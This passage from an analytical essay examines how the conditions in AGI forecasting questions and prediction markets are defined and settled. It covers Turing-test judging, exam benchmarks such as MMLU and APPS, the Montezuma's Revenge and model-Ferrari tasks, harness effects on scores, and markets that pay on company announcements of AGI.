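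This problem affects the four versions to different degrees. The weak and strong questions accept a developer's credible statement in place of a test, but Barnett's later question resolves only when somebody publishes a credible document reporting that an AI has passed. That makes it the clearest definition of the four and quite possibly the slowest to resolve. The bet has a final session planned for 2029. Anyone who calls for an earlier session has to pay for it, and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two early sessions.

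Manifold's market *AGI When?*, which refers to both Barnett's rules and the bet's, resolves to the year in which a system capable of passing such a test exists. It can resolve without anyone organising a test, but someone then has to decide what the judges would have concluded.

### Refusals and confessions

Some forecasters have argued that mainstream models would fail the long test, however intelligent they became, because their answers to certain questions would reveal that they were AIs. If a judge asked an ordinary commercial chatbot whether it was an AI, it would probably say yes. If another judge asked how to make a chemical weapon, a person would say they had no idea or ask why the judge wanted to know, whereas a chatbot tends to decline in a polite paragraph that is recognizably an AI's.

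Such a failure reflects the developer's policy and is very little evidence of what the model can do. Jones and Bergen make the same point about models with no prompt, which would fail "for trivial reasons". Their persona prompt was enough to handle direct questions about being human, which came up in 19% of games. Refusals are harder to remove with a prompt, because companies train models to keep refusing whatever role a user gives them, and a determined expert would try to trigger one right away. The developer could train a special version that plays a person throughout the test, but it would need a reason to make one, and under the unity requirement that version would also have to pass the exams and play the video game or build the car.

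Judges can also identify a program when it answers questions that most people couldn't. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, observed that a program that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. "No idea" would be a better answer in the contest, although it would be useless elsewhere. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges who chose a witness as human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were right unusually often. To pass, a very capable system therefore has to hide much of its ability, and if it doesn't hide it well, the test produces a false negative.

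### Is this the hardest condition?

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that conversation is the hardest of the weak question's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices that a program gets confused about dates can spend the rest of the conversation on dates, whereas the questions on an SAT paper stay the same even if a student is bad at geometry. To pass, the program must therefore have no weakness that a judge can find.

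That is a good argument about what judges could do, but most judges don't do it. The post's evidence was personal experience with *Human or Not*, an online game of two-minute chats, in which even an unpractised judge could supposedly tell bots from people most of the time. *Who are you?* reports less impressive results from over 1.5 million players, who were right in 60% of games against a bot, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Jones and Bergen's judges were free to ask anything, but they mostly made small talk and were fooled by GPT-4.5.

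The claim is more plausible for the informed judges that Metaculus has in mind, and may well be true of them. But fooling those judges is hard partly because the system must conceal knowledge and keep up a false identity, which has little to do with matching people at most kinds of mental work. If conversation is the last of the four conditions that a system meets, forecasters will have to ask whether the system had previously lacked some general ability, had only been bad at deception, or had not been tested because nobody had organised the test.

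## Exam and benchmark thresholds

The weak AGI question uses Winograd schemas and the mathematics section of the SAT, and the strong question uses MMLU and APPS. Today's best models could probably pass all four tests, but this is hard to show from published scores. That is surprising, because a written test produces a score without anyone having to judge a conversation and so should be the easiest part of an AGI question to settle.

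### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too large. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase instead of the trophy. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of these pairs in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. People work out the pronoun without noticing any ambiguity, apparently from what they know about objects and containers, and a program seemed to need the same knowledge. The pairing also defeats simple tricks such as always picking the nearest noun, which gets one sentence of each pair right and so does no better than guessing.

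*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs beat the test in less than a decade. The best of six programs in a 2016 competition scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. By November 2019, a language model had scored 90.1% on 273 of the original sentences. People had scored 92.1% and 96.5% in two studies and 86.5% in a third, so one group of humans would have missed a 90% threshold.

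Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues presented that model in *WinoGrande* (2019). They suspected that such scores exaggerated models' common sense, so they paid crowd workers to write a much larger set of problems, then used an algorithm to remove those that a program could answer from statistical patterns in the wording. People scored 94.0% on the remaining problems, and the best model scored 79.1%.

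The weak question opened two months later. It gives WinoGrande as an example of a robust set of Winograd problems and also accepts a comparable set on which people score at least 90%. A system called UNICORN later reached 91.2% on WinoGrande after training on problems of the same kind. General-purpose models took longer to approach that score, with GPT-3 at 77.7% in 2020 and GPT-4 at 87.5% in 2023. In a tally reported by Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick credits GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition. That looks premature, because GPT-3 scored only 88.3% even on the easier original sentences.

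Current models would very probably pass, but there are few recent WinoGrande scores. *WinoWhat* (2025) listed recent results, and the highest was still GPT-4's score from 2023.

### SAT mathematics

In an invented SAT-style question, a straight line on a grid crosses the vertical axis at 3 and passes through (2, 7), and the test-taker must find its equation, y = 2x + 3. In 2020 such a question seemed a fair test because a system working from images of the pages had to read the text, interpret the graph and do the mathematics.

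The threshold is the 75th percentile of that year's students, which was 600 points out of 800 in 2016. Mollick's tally lists GPT-4 as having passed it, and OpenAI reported a score of 700 when it released the model in March 2023. But OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them, and the weak question requires the system to work from images alone, so a strict judge might have rejected that result. The leading models can now do mathematics far beyond school level and routinely read images, so this condition is unlikely to delay the weak question's resolution.

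### MMLU

MMLU is a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One of its mathematics questions asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. (The answer is 40.) A law question asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can claim damages after he ignores a no-trespassing sign and is injured by a bomb buried in the driveway.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) designed the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to cover things people have to study, because models were already close to human scores on common sense. They chose a wide range of subjects to expose a model's blind spots. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test takers where they had the figures and educated guesses elsewhere. The strong question's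 90% average therefore requires one system to do as well, on average, as a very good candidate in each subject.

MMLU scores rose faster than forecasters expected. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for the Chinchilla model, already above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2023. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* later resolved at 86.4%. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, obtained by sampling 32 answers to each question. The strong question limits a system to one attempt at each programming problem but has no such rule for MMLU.

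Metaculus member isinlor (2020) asked only about MMLU in *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields*. That question resolved to June 20, 2025.

### APPS

For programming, the strong question requires "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0%" on the interview-level problems in APPS. "Top-1" means the system submits one program for each problem. "Strict accuracy" means a problem counts as solved only if the program passes every test case. The test set has 3,000 interview-level problems, so a system must solve at least 2,700.

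Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, took the problems for the APPS benchmark from websites where programmers practise, and designed the benchmark to resemble how employers assess candidates. One problem gives a string of digits and asks how many of its substrings are even numbers. For 1234 the answer is six: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. To solve a problem, a system has to understand a description averaging 293 words, choose a method and write a program that works and runs fast enough. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that models often found a correct solution that ran too slowly to pass.

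People wrote the set's 232,421 reference solutions, but that doesn't show how many problems one programmer would solve on the first try. Probably few programmers could solve 90% of them.

In 2021 the best interview-level score on APPS was 0.70%, and GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 test problems across all levels. A Metaculus question from August 2022 asked forecasters to predict the best APPS scores through 2025, but only on the easier introductory problems. Today's models are far better at programming, but nobody is known to have published an interview-level APPS score for any leading model.

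### Questions the system has already seen

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Students collected the MMLU questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The APPS problems also came from public websites. The weak question specifies SAT papers from about 2015 to 2020, which are older than any current model.

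Suppose a system can solve 80% of the questions on a test by itself and has memorised the answers to half of them. It gets the memorised half right and 80% of the other half, so it scores

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, or 90%.

The figures are invented, but a system like this would reach a 90% threshold with an ability ten points lower.

It is hard to tell how much contamination has raised benchmark scores. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in the APPS paper that memorisation could not explain all of a model's success, because models did worse on harder problems and pure memorisation should work equally well at every difficulty level. The argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out partial memorisation.

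Some questions exclude contaminated systems. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ruled out any model "specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset", a restriction that the strong question lacks. The rule covers only deliberate training, not copies of the test that a developer collected by accident with other web data. Keeping the answers secret protects a test better, and *WinoGrande* withheld the answers to its test set. But *WinoWhat* points out that researchers responded by reporting scores on a second set whose answers are public, which removes most of the protection.

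### Methods built for the test

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on thousands of questions similar to the test's, without using any from the test itself. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that their best model scored 59% on WinoGrande after training on 800 examples and 79% after 41,000. The model's general common sense probably did not improve nearly as much as its score.

The creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge meant it to test programs whose developers claimed to have solved the general problem of working out what pronouns refer to. They saw no point in training a program specifically to solve the schemas. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the creators by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow task without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the creators,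 concede that he was right. They note, among other evidence, that models that picked the correct noun often could not identify the correct explanation for that choice.

Their verdict applies to models from 2022 and earlier, and models have improved a lot since. But it means that, if the aim was to detect common sense, the first scores above 90% were false positives.

### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a system loses a mark for a correct answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, a 2024 audit, estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, including wrong keys, unclear questions and questions with several correct answers. The estimate is based on a sample of questions that people rechecked by hand.

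If a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 1 − *e*. To score 90%, a system must correctly answer 0.90 ÷ (1 − *e*) of the questions whose keys are right, assuming it never gives a wrong answer that matches a faulty key.

| Share of keys that are wrong | Score of a system that is always correct | Correct answers needed on the sound questions to score 90% |
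|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 2% | 98% | 91.8% |
| 6.49% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 33% | 67% | Impossible |

The row for 6.49% is a worst case for MMLU, because it is calculated as if every error were a wrong answer in the key. A system could still reach 90%, but it could lose only 3.5 points through its own mistakes instead of 10. If all the errors were wrong answers in the key, a score of 98% would be a sign that the system had seen the key, because it would have to reproduce some of the key's mistakes to score that high.

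The errors matter much more for a minimum score in each subject, which the strong question used to set at 75%, than for an average across subjects. In virology, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57% of the questions checked and wrong answer keys in 33% (30% in another passage). A system that answered every virology question correctly would therefore score about 67% to 70% and fail. With 33% of the keys wrong, it could reach 75% only by giving the keyed answer instead of the correct one on about a quarter of the miskeyed questions. In an average that counts all 57 subjects equally, the same wrong keys would lower its score by only 0.6 points (33 ÷ 57).

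Metaculus later dropped the minimum. Errors in the virology answer key make that change look more sensible, whatever the reason for it, although correcting the key would have been better.

APPS grades programs with test cases, which can also be faulty. About 890 of the 5,000 test problems have only two test cases, and a wrong program can pass these by luck when each answer is either "yes" or "no". Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 such problems where a 2021 model's programs had passed and found that eight of the programs were wrong. These eight were under 1% of all the problems with two test cases, so they barely affected the overall score. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. If the tests rejected correct programs on more than 10% of the interview-level problems, even a flawless programmer would miss the threshold.

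### When a benchmark falls out of use

Developers publish benchmark scores largely to show that a new model beats its rivals. Once all the leading models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and developers move on to harder ones. *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) treats ordinary coding ability as already well evaluated and adapts APPS, a coding benchmark, into a harder test in which models must prove that their programs are correct.

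An AGI question that stays open until about 2200 will almost certainly outlast its benchmarks, and it may then go unresolved because models have become too good for anyone to bother running the test. This is more likely when the wording requires a particular test procedure. Lawrence (2023), in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*, asked about MMLU scores from tests that first show the model a few worked examples, so a score obtained another way would not strictly settle the question. Metaculus annulled it on September 7, 2025. The forecasters' median date was then May 26, 2025, which means they thought the event had more likely than not already happened.

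The strong question depends less on published scores because a developer's credible statement or a committee's ruling can replace one. Anyone with access to a model could also run APPS, which is public and would cost far less than a two-hour test with expert judges. Metaculus named a leaderboard to settle doubtful cases in its MMLU forecasts, but the leaderboard's operators may also lose interest in an old benchmark.

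### A named test or an equivalent one

The weak question allows a comparable set of Winograd schemas, while the strong question names MMLU and APPS and does not provide for substitutes. When a question names a benchmark, forecasters know exactly what they are predicting and can extrapolate from past scores, but errors in the benchmark can also affect how the question resolves. If somebody corrected the MMLU key and a system scored 91% with the new key but 89% with the old one, the system would fail under a literal reading of the strong question.

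Accepting an equivalent test avoids this problem and allows fresh questions that no model has seen. But someone must then decide which tests are equivalent, and the choice can change the date by years. A model passed 90% on the original Winograd sentences before the weak question opened. On WinoGrande, UNICORN passed that mark later with special training, and GPT-4 still fell short in 2023 without it. The word "robust" probably excludes the original sentences, 37 of which a program can solve from common word associations, but WinoGrande also has flaws. One of its problems states that the tables were round and the tablecloths square, then asks which were square.

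A question writer could combine the two approaches by naming a benchmark, accepting corrected answer keys, and allowing a replacement only if people of the same background score about the same on both. Sakaguchi and colleagues call for benchmarks that keep changing as models improve. That would suit researchers, who need a test that current models still fail, but forecasters can't sensibly predict when a system will pass a test that gets harder each time a system passes it.

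## The video game and the model car

Each Metaculus question has one condition that a system can't meet by talking or answering exam questions. The weak question requires playing a video game, and the strong one requires assembling a model car. In both tasks, the system has to repeatedly act, see what happened and choose its next move.

### A game with few rewards

*Montezuma's Revenge* came out in the 1980s for the Atari 2600 console. The player guides an explorer through a pyramid full of traps, enemies and locked doors. The weak question limits the system to 100 hours of real-time play for all 24 rooms. It also requires the system to learn the game from the picture on the screen, using the standard controls.

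Atari games were a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. At first it presses buttons roughly at random. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random moves soon score a few points, which gives the program something to learn from. *Montezuma's Revenge* gives no points until the player picks up a key. The player must first climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a platform, climb down again, dodge an enemy and climb another ladder, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If random button presses completed each of those six moves one time in 20 (an invented figure), the program would reach the key about once in 64 million attempts. DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned many other Atari games by 2015, scored zero on *Montezuma's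 Revenge* after 200 million frames.

People find the start of the game much easier because they already know what keys, doors and ladders are for, so the game looked like a fair test of whether a system could apply general knowledge in a new setting. The 100-hour limit made the test stricter. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, and DQN scored zero after using about nine times as many.

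### Programs built to explore

Programs began to make progress when researchers rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar places as well as for scoring. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) added a bonus that shrinks as the program sees similar screens again, and the program learned to get through 15 rooms.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured novelty differently. One neural network, with random settings that never change, turns each screen into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network's error is small for screens like the ones it has trained on and large for new ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. A program trained only on this bonus, without the score, still found more than half the rooms.

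The table converts the amount of play these programs needed into hours, at 60 frames a second.

| Program | Frames of play | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 930 | Score of zero |
| Bonus for rarely seen screens (2016) | 50 million | 230 | 15 rooms |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 1.97 billion in most experiments | 9,100 | Best version often found 22 rooms |
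| Go-Explore (2019) | 640 million on average | 3,000 | Finished the first level |

The last row covers only the successful runs. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that 57% of runs finished the level within 1.2 billion frames, on a version of the game in which the same moves always have the same result. A second stage of training produced programs that could handle some randomness. Uber, which developed Go-Explore, announced that the method could reliably finish all three of the game's distinct levels. Later levels are nearly identical, and one run reached level 159.

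OpenAI announced that the 2018 program periodically found all 24 rooms. The weak question opened more than a year later, so a specialised program had already explored them all, though with far more than 100 hours of play. That program could not have sat an exam or described what it was doing. The condition is therefore difficult mostly because of the time limit and the rule that the same system must pass the other three tests. Some forecasters recognised this, including a trader on the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* who bet on No, citing the game and the "unified system" rule.

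### GPT-6 Astra plays the game

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an early attempt to show that a general-purpose system could meet the Montezuma condition, using a much simpler platform game as a substitute. A blogger tested Operator, OpenAI's AI agent that controls a web browser, soon after its release in early 2025. Operator worked out several of the rules but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving. It finished after the blogger told it to keep pressing "up". The blogger concludes that the original intention of the condition had been met, while conceding that the real game's visual and motor demands were far beyond Operator. That conclusion is too generous, because the condition requires the system to play from the screen, and Operator failed at that until a person helped.

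In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, play *Montezuma's Revenge* itself. Astra reached the third level. Krug's setup paused the game while the model reasoned, and he doubted whether the run met the detailed criteria.

| Clause | Did the run meet it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual input only | Unclear | Whether the model worked from screen images alone, without positions or room numbers read from the game's memory |
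| Standard controls | Probably | Whether every move was one a joystick allows, with no use of saved positions to undo mistakes |
| Learns the game | Unclear | Whether knowledge from before the run counts |
| All 24 rooms | Unclear | Whether Astra entered every room on the first level |
| Under 100 hours of real-time play | Probably, if pauses don't count | Whether the clock measures the game or the whole run |

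None of the clauses is clearly unmet. A player can finish the first level without entering all of its rooms, so a fast run to level 3 could miss some of them. The clause about rooms is the easiest to overlook, because reaching level 3 sounds like more than the question asks. The gap in the evidence would be small, since a system that can finish two levels could very probably visit the remaining rooms if asked.

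The pause is a more serious objection because the game depends on timing. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose models on 20 Atari games and stops the game while a model decides what to do. It gives an example from *Assault* in which an enemy shot hits the player about 0.2 seconds after appearing. A model that needs several seconds for each decision could not play at normal speed.

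Still, the pause probably shouldn't disqualify the run. The standard software for Atari research advances a game only when a program sends its next action, so it also paused for DQN and its successors. The limit is worded as the "equivalent" of 100 hours, which makes sense as a way to convert frames into time for programs that play many copies of a game at once. On that reading, the limit covers the amount of gameplay and excludes the time a system takes to choose its actions.

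The two ways of counting can give very different totals. Notebookcheck, a technology site, describes a run in which Astra finished the puzzle game *Portal*, again with the game paused while it computed its next move. The run took roughly 24 hours, and the player who set it up cut the recording to a video of about two hours. At the same ratio, 100 hours of wall-clock time would allow only about eight hours of play in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

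The meaning of "learn" is harder to settle for a model like Astra. DQN started with no information about any game, so everything it could do came from playing. A language model has probably been trained on descriptions of *Montezuma's Revenge*, perhaps including full solutions, and during a run it usually learns by keeping notes while its neural network stays the same. This prior exposure doesn't seem to disqualify Astra, because the condition limits play and doesn't prohibit reading, and a person who reads a guide first still has to learn to play. A strict judge could disagree and say that Astra had learned the game before it started playing. Allowing prior exposure also makes the result weaker evidence that the system can cope with something new.

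Other tests don't clearly show how well general-purpose models play fast games. Fu and colleagues found that these models often misjudged which way objects were moving and sometimes repeated the same actions whatever the screen showed. Programs trained for a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. But their benchmark left out games with rewards as rare as those in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the general-purpose models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were older than Astra.

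There is no known ruling on Krug's run, and no known later attempt settles the unclear clauses. A list of questions on Metaculus from the second half of 2026 shows both AGI questions still open. Even a flawless run would meet only one of the weak question's four conditions.

### What counts as the system

Krug's pause was part of the harness around the model. A harness can affect the result much more than a pause does, as Astra's scores on another set of games show. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results for Astra with two different harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

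The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores at several reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
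| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the standard harness.

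Constantin's headline goes too far, though. The adapter lets the model keep the thinking it has already done, as a person playing the same games would, but it doesn't solve any games. It would be just as reasonable to say the standard harness held the model back. Constantin is right that a comparison that spread after Astra's release, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is unfair. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

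If a forecasting question had set a threshold of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying a harness, Astra would have passed with one harness and failed with another. The Metaculus questions don't specify a harness either, but this affects some of their conditions more than others. A multiple-choice question fits into a single request, so what the harness stores afterwards hardly matters. Exploring a pyramid in a video game, talking to a judge for two hours and assembling a model car all require a system to keep track of what it has done.

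More memory isn't always better, either. Fu and colleagues found that models tended to fall into loops when the harness gave them the full record of a game, so their main tests used a short selection of recent and important moments. A developer can partly choose the score by trying several such harness designs and reporting only the best result.

Some models can now write their own harnesses. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes a programmer's months of work on software to help language models play NetHack, a notoriously difficult text-based adventure game. Astra then built its own harness without any of Kenny's code and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. It is hard to argue that this harness isn't part of Astra's ability, because Astra made it. By contrast, a person who designs a harness around one game's difficulties contributes some of the intelligence that the test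 is supposed to find in the machine.

A question writer could deal with most of this by requiring the same harness for every condition and excluding anything people built for one of the tasks. This rule would allow a general memory feature but not a map of the pyramid. It would also make the unity requirement easier to apply, because judges could check the software without deciding how unified a neural network is.

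### Assembling the Ferrari

The Ferrari 312 T4 in the strong question was a 1979 Formula One car, and a 1:8 scale model of it is a little over half a metre long. Manifold's copy of the question requires "general robotic capabilities" of the type that could assemble such a model autonomously, given suitable robot hardware.

To build a detailed model car from a kit, a robot has to match each drawing to the right part, which may differ only slightly from other parts. It has to pick up small screws, line up parts that hide each other from view and press them together hard enough to join them without breaking them. Early mistakes may not show until much later, when a wheel doesn't turn or a panel doesn't fit, and the robot then has to work out which step to undo.

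The kit takes many steps to build, so the robot must be very reliable at each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the kit takes 500 operations and the robot can't repair its mistakes. If it gets each operation right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 61%. A robot that looks very competent in a short video could therefore still be almost certain to fail at the whole kit. Being able to notice and correct errors would help a great deal.

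No robot is known to have assembled this kit, or a similar one, from its instructions. In the best-known demonstrations of 2025, robots did shorter jobs. A Google DeepMind robot folded an origami fox, and Physical Intelligence's robots assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. The developers had trained the robots on those jobs, whereas the Metaculus condition requires a general ability to follow instructions. These demonstrations are also a poor guide to what robots could do by late 2026.

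More recent work on robotics offers only indirect evidence. In an analysis of how fast robot production could grow, the research group Epoch AI assumes that human engineers and workers run the factories, and expects humanoid robots to help build other robots only after many capable ones are in use. The assumption is partly a simplification, and the analysis is about how many robots companies can make, not how skilful the robots are. Still, it suggests that robots were not yet doing much of this kind of assembly.

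Judges could interpret the condition in many ways. It allows "the equivalent of" the Ferrari kit, but kits can be equivalent in the number of parts, the precision required or the time a person needs to build them. A plastic model that snaps together might have as many pieces but be far easier to build. Flat-pack furniture also has readable instructions, but it has fewer, larger parts. The assembly must be satisfactory, which could mean that the result looks like the picture on the box or that every moving part works. The condition sets no time limit, so a robot could take a month.

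The condition doesn't limit how many attempts can come before the one successful demonstration. Even the robot with a 0.7% chance of success would succeed about once in 150 attempts. A company could also train a robot on one kit until it could build that kit and nothing else. The words "general robotic capabilities" should exclude such a robot, but judges who see one successful assembly can't tell whether the ability is general unless they choose the kit themselves on the day of the demonstration.

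### Should AGI need a body?

Descriptions of intelligent machines have long included physical tasks. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, would count a machine as AGI when it could go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

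One reason to keep such tests is that handling objects is largely a mental skill. When someone threads a small screw into a hole they can't see, most of the difficulty lies in interpreting what their fingers feel and adjusting in time. Leaving this skill out because it is hard for machines would make the definition easier to meet without a good reason. The tests also matter for a practical reason. Much paid work is physical, so anyone who uses an AGI forecast to plan for changes in employment needs to know whether the forecast includes machines that can do that work.

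ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition seems to include physical skills, although ARC Prize's benchmark takes place entirely on a screen.

One argument for leaving physical tasks out of the definition is that an engineer who loses the use of both hands is no less intelligent and can still tell somebody else how to build the model car. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes human cognition as its model and draws on a theory behind most modern intelligence tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones, such as induction and associative memory. People can demonstrate both of these narrow abilities without assembling anything. A robot may also fail to build the car because its fingers are clumsy or its sensors are poor, which reveals little about the software that controls it.

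The strong question partly allows for this objection. Because it assumes "appropriate actuators", the software is judged on what it could do with good enough hands. But nobody can demonstrate the ability without a robot, so slow progress in building hands can still delay the date. A developer could avoid the delay by credibly stating that its system is capable, but it is hard to see why anyone would believe this if the system had never controlled a robot.

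A fairer test would separate the two abilities by letting the system watch through a camera and direct a person who follows its instructions exactly. If the person ends up with a finished model Ferrari, the system can read the plans, recognise the parts and correct mistakes, and lacks only control of movement. That would be enough if AGI means matching people across most kinds of mental work, and the case against requiring a body is stronger under that definition. The robot test would still be worth running separately, since the result matters to anyone who assembles things for a living.

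## Markets that pay when a company announces AGI

Several AGI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi are announcement markets, which pay if a company says it has achieved AGI, whatever its system can do. They avoid the kind of judgement needed to settle a question about the model Ferrari, where somebody has to judge the finished car and decide whether the robot could have built something else.

A company's announcement of AGI is much easier to verify than a system's abilities, because traders can look up who made it, when, and in what words. To verify abilities, someone must get access to the system, choose the tests, and defend that choice to traders who lost money. The drawback is that the company decides when to make the announcement and how to phrase it.

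### Three sets of rules

Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* opened on October 28, 2025. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a page on a site that grades the clarity of market rules, reproduces the full text. Kalshi has one market on OpenAI and another on any company. Solflare, a crypto wallet through which people can trade both, gives their rules in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*

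| | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | A company officially announces that it has achieved AGI |
| Required wording | None given | None given | An explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI |
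| Excluded wording | None given | None given | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI", without such a statement |
| Evidence | Mainly official information from OpenAI, but also a consensus of credible reporting | OpenAI | The company, US securities filings and 19 named news organisations |
| Latest deadline | End of 2026 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |

None of the three markets defines AGI. A company could use a weak definition, such as a program that can plan a holiday, and announce that it had achieved AGI, and traders who had bet on Yes would collect. Conversely, an announcement of "superintelligence" might not count under Kalshi's any-company rule, even though it is a bigger claim, because it wouldn't mention AGI.

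The any-company market has strict rules about wording but very loose rules about which companies count. Any publicly traded company qualifies, and so does any private one whose identity is verifiable and whose business at least two of the listed news organisations have covered. A small start-up could therefore settle the market. If 30 companies each had an independent 3% chance of making the announcement by the deadline, the chance of at least one announcement would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The outcome depends mostly on the least cautious company, which may not have the best system.

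ClearMarket grades the Polymarket rule C because the rule accepts several sources without specifying which prevails if they conflict. That is slightly harsh, since the rule makes official information from OpenAI the primary source. But the rule leaves open what happens if reporters describe an announcement that OpenAI never published.

### Who settles a market

Kalshi's procedure is the simplest. A staff member decides whether the facts meet the criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a review of recent disputes. In one dispute, Kalshi had promised to settle a market on the size of the Oscars audience once a major news outlet published the figure. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first, reasoning that the article had already met the criteria. By the same logic, an AGI announcement would probably count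 even if the company withdrew it the next day.

Polymarket settles disputed outcomes through the UMA oracle, a system in which holders of the UMA token vote on the result. In the OpenAI market, only accounts on an approved list can propose an outcome. If somebody challenges the proposal, token holders stake their tokens and vote, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners.

The forfeits give voters a reason to choose the answer they expect to win. Usually that is the true answer, because voters expect each other to choose it. Token holders also want people to trust the oracle, since the token loses value if they don't. According to Astral Codex Ten, the system works most of the time.

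Voting works less well when the truth is unclear, because voters then look for other signs of how the vote will go. The strongest sign is a recommendation from Polymarket, which voters almost always follow. In a vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, traders who had bet on Yes pushed for a decision while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late to change the result. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to Yes, and 99% of the vote went that way. An AGI announcement with unclear wording could easily lead to a similar dispute.

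Manifold relies on the people who write its questions to judge the outcomes, which causes trouble when one of them leaves. The creator of *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI* used the Charter's definition of AGI and counted as a "hint" any action that OpenAI had reserved for the arrival of AGI, such as cutting Microsoft off from one of its systems. The creator promised to judge hints "subjectively" and not to trade, but later deleted the account, leaving the decision to Manifold's moderators. One trader complained that everybody was now betting on how a moderator would interpret the creator's interpretation of the question.

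Another Manifold market, *AI Singularity (props)*, relies on an AI to determine the outcome by searching the web and the social network X. The market covers announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and requires an explicit official statement. Using an AI avoids the risk that a human judge deletes their account, but the AI still has to decide whether a statement is explicit and official.

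Metaculus's administrators can annul a question that is hard to resolve. Kalshi also has a procedure for such cases, but it involves paying traders. One such case arose at the 2026 Super Bowl, where the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during Bad Bunny's halftime show, but it was unclear whether she was singing along. Traders had bet over $47 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket on who would perform.

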